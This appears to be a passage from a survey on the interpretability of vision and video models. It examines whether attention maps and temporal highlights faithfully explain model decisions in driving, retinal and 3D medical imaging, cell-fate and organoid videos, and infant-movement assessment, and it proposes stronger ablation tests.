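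The fall from 4.22 to 2.67 shows that people responded to how well the path matched the clips, not just to the attractive format. Even a random trajectory scored slightly higher than the correct body pose or verbal description, so those alternatives seem to have been hard to interpret on these videos.

Lee and colleagues also ran a study on video questions, again with 50 people. They included only questions that both models had answered correctly and showed participants the same answer with each explanation, which rules out a preference for the more accurate model. Participants preferred the trajectories to verbal motion concepts in 70.4% of comparisons and to body poses in 85.6%. Because every answer was correct, participants never had to use an explanation to spot a wrong one.

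Separate tests on the model support the faithfulness of the concepts. On clips labelled by direction, removing the trajectory concepts that matched the true direction lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 56.9%. Removing the same number of concepts for the opposite direction changed it only slightly, to 82.2%. So the classifier depended on the right kind of movement, and people liked seeing that movement. No one has yet tested whether seeing it helps them predict the classifier's output.

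The cooking-video experiment showed that accurate explanations improved people's work, but not which part of the explanation helped. The trajectory study isolated a type of explanation much better but measured only preference and perceived fit. Baer and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that the preferred explanation would also lead to fewer errors.

### Regions and moments compared

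A person can compare a highlighted region with the rest of a photo at a glance. To check a highlighted moment, they have to play that part of the video, usually with some of what comes before and after, and then decide what in those frames mattered. This suggests that temporal explanations take longer to check than spatial ones and are easier to misread. Researchers have tested parts of this argument but have not directly compared the two kinds of explanation.

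Nourani and colleagues found that people worked faster with marked segments, even when the segments were wrong, evidently because they didn't have to search the whole video. But Müller cites studies in which heatmaps slowed people down. None of these studies timed the same people checking both a highlighted region and a highlighted moment.

The evidence on how people interpret highlights is also incomplete. Baer and colleagues' participants could use a highlighted stretch and still misidentify the pattern in it, even though a line chart can be seen all at once. Highlighted regions are similarly ambiguous, because a bright patch on a horse's leg doesn't show whether the network responded to the leg's shape, colour or outline. A highlighted moment is probably more ambiguous, since it includes everything in the frame and any change between frames.

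Wrongly highlighted regions and moments may also do different kinds of harm. In the age-estimation study, even random heatmaps made no significant difference, and the whole face stayed visible. In the cooking study, the wrong bars may have changed which part of the video people watched. A misleading moment could therefore keep people from seeing the evidence they need, while a misleading region usually leaves it in view. These two experiments can't prove this because their tasks and systems were too different.

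None of these studies varied spatial and temporal explanations separately with the same users. The cooking-video system changed the segments and the scores for actions, objects and locations together. MoTIF's human evaluation added a time window to a list of concepts but didn't vary regions. The trajectory explanations combine place and movement in one drawing.

A direct test could show the same people a video and the model's answer with a heatmap and a set of time bars, each either correct or swapped, in all four combinations. Participants could judge the answer alone, then again after seeing the explanation, as they did with written explanations in *Believing without Seeing* (2025). Including many wrong answers would show whether the highlighted region or moment helped people reject them, and recording what people replayed would show how much checking each one took.

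## Attention as evidence in driving, medicine and biology

The researchers who build a model are usually the first to interpret its attention, and they often compare it with what an expert would look at. For example, *Latent-WAM* (2026) reports that a training method shifted a driving model's attention from the background to lane markings and drivable areas. The paper presents this as confirmation that the model selects information to suit the situation. Attention maps show where the weights fall, but not whether the car would drive differently if the lane markings were hidden. Researchers had run that kind of test on a driving model nine years earlier.

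### Regions that change the steering

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network to steer using video from one front camera. The network divides each frame into 10 rows of 20 cells and gives each cell a softmax weight. Adding attention hardly changed the steering error, which on one dataset was 2.44 to 2.56 degrees with attention and 2.54 degrees with the same image encoder but no attention.

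Kim and Canny expected some of the bright regions to be irrelevant. They reasoned that an attention layer has to select everything that might matter before later layers determine what does, so it may highlight trees and bushes where road signs often stand. To find such regions, they grouped the bright areas into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time and ran the network again. If the steering prediction got no worse, they removed the blob from the map. They discarded 62% of the blobs on one dataset and 58% on another.

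By this test, a person who trusted the original map would have been wrong about most of the highlighted regions. The exact percentages are less certain, because the test can discard a lane marking that the network uses if the other marking is enough to steer by, and a black patch on the road may itself change the steering. Kim and Canny would have needed to black out random patches of the same size to measure the patch's own effect.

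*VLG-Drive* (2026) includes a random control for a newer driving model, which plans a path by attending to a grid of internal memory cells. The most attended cells clearly mattered to the plan. Replacing the top 5% moved the points on the planned path by 0.717 metres, compared with 0.066 metres for the same number of random cells and 0.0009 metres for the least attended 5%.

The paper also describes these cells as concentrated along the driving path, which is less certain. A strip around the path received 12.89% of the attention, about six times its share of the grid, but 87% fell elsewhere. Replacing only the cells in the strip, and then equally attended cells outside it, would show whether the path itself matters. Even then, a memory cell may contain information from other parts of the scene.

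### Attention compared with doctors' annotations

Alghamdi, Alsolami and Saleh (2026), in *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection*, built a model to detect four kinds of diabetic damage in photographs of the retina. A separate learned query for each kind produces a score and an attention map over a 32-by-32 grid. The researchers trained one version to match its attention to specialists' outlines of the damage in the training images, and another without that requirement.

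| Result on two test sets | Attention trained on outlines | Attention not trained on outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (mean average precision) | 0.792 and 0.878 | 0.779 and 0.855 |
| Ranking of damaged areas above the rest of the retina (0.5 is chance) | 0.948–0.996 | 0.751–0.933 |
| Attention inside the retina | about 99% | 69–84% |
| Average fall in the model's score as attended pixels disappear | 0.164–0.370 | 0.029–0.267 |

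The second version detected damage almost as well, although 16% to 31% of its attention fell on the black border around the retina. Its maps also varied much more between training runs. A model can therefore be accurate even when its attention map looks wrong to a doctor.

Alghamdi and colleagues suggest that the encoder spreads information across the whole image, so a query can find evidence of damage in a token far from the damage. If so, a bright border in the attention map may correctly show where the query gets its information. The masking test can't settle this because it changes pixels, and the border's pixels show nothing. Blocking the query's attention to the border tokens would be a better test.

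The first version matches the outlines partly because of its training, so the masking result is more informative. A comparison with removing pixels in random order would strengthen that result.

Good placement didn't guarantee a good diagnosis either. On one test set, attention ranked microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels, above the rest of the retina with a score of 0.952. But the model could barely distinguish images with microaneurysms from images without them (AUROC 0.584). Of the 101 images without microaneurysms, 100 contained haemorrhages, many of them just as small and dark. The model gave these images an average probability of 0.807, compared with 0.857 for images with microaneurysms.

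*Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) found a similar result in medical vision-language models. When a model answered a question wrongly from one scan and correctly from a paired scan, its attention maps for the two scans differed little.

In Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025), in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, the two kinds of weight come apart more visibly. Their model treats a three-dimensional scan as a stack of slices, much as a video model treats a clip as a series of frames. It has one set of attention weights over the slices and another over the patches within each slice. A radiologist who didn't know which model had produced each map judged 50 maps for each type of scan:

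| Scan | Highlighted the correct slice | Highlighted the core of the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 40 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Chest CT | 49 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Knee MRI | 47 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

In knee scans, the model nearly always highlighted the right slice but rarely the torn cartilage in it. Müller-Franzes and colleagues conclude that attention makes the model easier to explain, because Grad-CAM maps from a convolutional network did far worse. But that comparison involves two different networks, and only one radiologist judged the maps. The researchers also needed to check how often always choosing the middle slice would have been correct, and whether hiding the highlighted slices changed the diagnosis.

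Poolpol and colleagues, whose breast MRI classifier has the same design, warn that preprocessing alone can make an attention map overlap with a lesion. In *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, Chung, Won and colleagues (2025) found that attention maps varied in usefulness across four medical datasets. The maps generally did better than Grad-CAM but worse than methods designed for transformers.

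### Cells that divide or die

The aim of *Understanding Cell Fate Decisions with Temporal Attention* was to learn about the cells as well as the model. The researchers took images of cancer cells every half hour and trained a transformer to predict from them whether each cell would divide or die. Each image sequence ended just before the cell did either. The model's accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes, was 94%.

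For each cell, the researchers took the 10% of frames that received the most attention in the model's last attention layer and compared them with the other 90%. Before division, the cell was larger and rounder in the high-attention frames and had more p53, a protein that responds to DNA damage. Before death, the cell was also larger and had more p53 in the high-attention frames, but it wasn't rounder.

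These differences may reflect when the frames were taken more than what the model used to make its predictions. Attention was highest in the last frame before division and around the fifth frame before death. If cells grow during the film and p53 builds up after chemotherapy, almost any selection of late frames will show larger cells with more p53. A position bias in the frame weights could favor late frames in this way. The researchers needed to compare each high-attention frame with a low-attention frame from about the same stage of another cell's film.

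The p53 result also doesn't show how the model distinguishes division from death, because p53 was higher in the high-attention frames for both outcomes. The attention weights don't show which outcome a frame counted towards. Each frame's token also passes through eight transformer layers before the last attention layer, so a late frame's token may carry information from earlier frames.

The researchers tested when the useful information appears by cutting frames from the end of each film. Without the last 20 frames (10 hours), the model was still right about 90% of the time on average. Without the last 50, it recognised 89.3% of the dying cells but only 34.2% of the dividing ones. They interpret this as evidence that signs of death appear over a longer period than signs of division.

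But the second figure means that the model labelled 65.8% of the dividing cells as dying. It may have predicted death whenever it detected no sign of division, which would keep the first figure high even if it detected no early signs of death.

The reverse test supports their interpretation better. With only the last five frames, the model recognised 94.2% of dividing cells and 68.7% of dying ones. With the last 80 frames, it recognised 94.6% of dying cells. The longer history helped it recognise death, which fits the broader attention curve for dying cells. Neither test specifically removed the high-attention frames. A test that did so would hide those frames wherever they fall and compare the effect with that of hiding equally late frames that received little attention.

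### Early frames in organoid videos

In *Spatio-Temporal Analysis of Patient-Derived Organoid Videos Using Deep Learning*, Fillioux, Gontran and colleagues (2023) filmed organoids, small clusters of cells grown from patients' tumours, for 100 hours during drug tests. They trained a model to predict the final amount of ATP, a molecule used to estimate how many cells are still alive.

The model's "temporal attention" is a list of 200 learned numbers, one for each frame. The model uses the same list for every video and doesn't compute it with a softmax, so these aren't attention weights in the usual sense. At most, the list can show which times are useful on average, because it doesn't adjust to events in a particular video.

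Fillioux and colleagues found that the first frames had higher attention weights than those after 24 hours, although they had expected the late frames to matter most because ATP is measured at the end. They suggest that an organoid's initial size largely determines its final ATP, as larger organoids tend to have more. This is plausible, but another of their results casts doubt on it. When they retrained the model on only the end of each video, it did best with about the last 15 frames, so it didn't need the beginning.

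The retrained model may have estimated the organoid's size from the late frames, so this result doesn't rule out the researchers' explanation. But a high weight on the first frames can have little effect if they look almost the same in every video, because it then adds almost the same amount to every prediction, and later layers can cancel that out. The weights might also depend on the training run, and the plot shows only one of the four models the researchers trained on different splits of the data.

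A direct test would swap the opening frames between videos and measure how much all four models' predictions worsen. The researchers could also have checked how well initial size alone predicts final ATP.

### The missing factor in the infant-movement model

As noted earlier, Nguyen-Thai and colleagues left the classifier's part out of their map of infant movements. In full, their model predicts the probability of normal fidgety movements from

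$$P = \sigma\Big(\sum_k \sum_j \alpha_k\, \beta_{k,j}\; w^\top z_{k,j} + b\Big)$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the temporal weight of clip $k$, $\beta_{k,j}$ is the spatial weight of body point $j$ in that clip, $z_{k,j}$ is the point's feature vector, and $w$ and $b$ belong to the classifier. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. The map shows only $\alpha_k \beta_{k,j}$.

As with the frames of the basketball clip, this loses both the size and the direction of the contribution. A wrist that adds to the evidence for normal movement can have the same colour on the map as an ankle that subtracts from it.

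The loss matters most for the infants the test is meant to identify. The researchers assumed that high weights mark fidgety movements. But the weights add up to one even if an infant makes no such movements, and the researchers rescaled the map to run from 0 to 1, so some part of it is always bright. A clinician could mistake that part for a sign of healthy movement. The published example can't reveal this problem because it shows a healthy infant.

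Both kinds of attention seem to have contributed to the model's gain in accuracy. The area under the ROC curve was 0.785 with spatial attention alone and 0.795 with temporal attention alone. Both values fall between those for no attention and for the full model, but the gain from either kind alone is smaller than the variation across random splits of the data. To support the map as an explanation, the researchers needed to plot the full contribution for infants with and without fidgety movements. They could then have frozen the movement of the highest-ranked body points and compared the effect with that of freezing random points.

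### When every map seems to make sense

In several of these studies, researchers treated attention that matched expert expectations as confirmation and surprising attention as a discovery. Nguyen-Thai and colleagues wrote that the match with one expert's marks "confirms" that their model highlights informative body parts and frames. When the organoid model gave early frames more weight than expected, Fillioux and colleagues looked for a biological reason. In the cell-fate study, the rounding of cells before division matched earlier research, but the p53 result was less obvious, and the researchers considered several of the protein's known functions to explain it.

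Each interpretation may be correct, but almost any map could have led to a positive conclusion, so the map did not really test the model. Kim and Canny also had a ready explanation for attention to trees and bushes, but they ran the network with each highlighted region removed and discarded most of the regions.

Expert annotations can be wrong too, so attention that disagrees with them is harder to interpret. Alghamdi and colleagues cite an independent review of one retinal dataset that increased the outlined area of hard exudates, a type of fatty deposit, by about half. They also cite a finding that colour photographs showed only 4.12% of the microaneurysms visible with an injected dye. Attention outside an outline may therefore mark damage that the specialists missed, or a harmless spot that looks like damage. The researchers say they can't tell these cases apart without new annotations,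 which they suggest making with dye images or several specialists.
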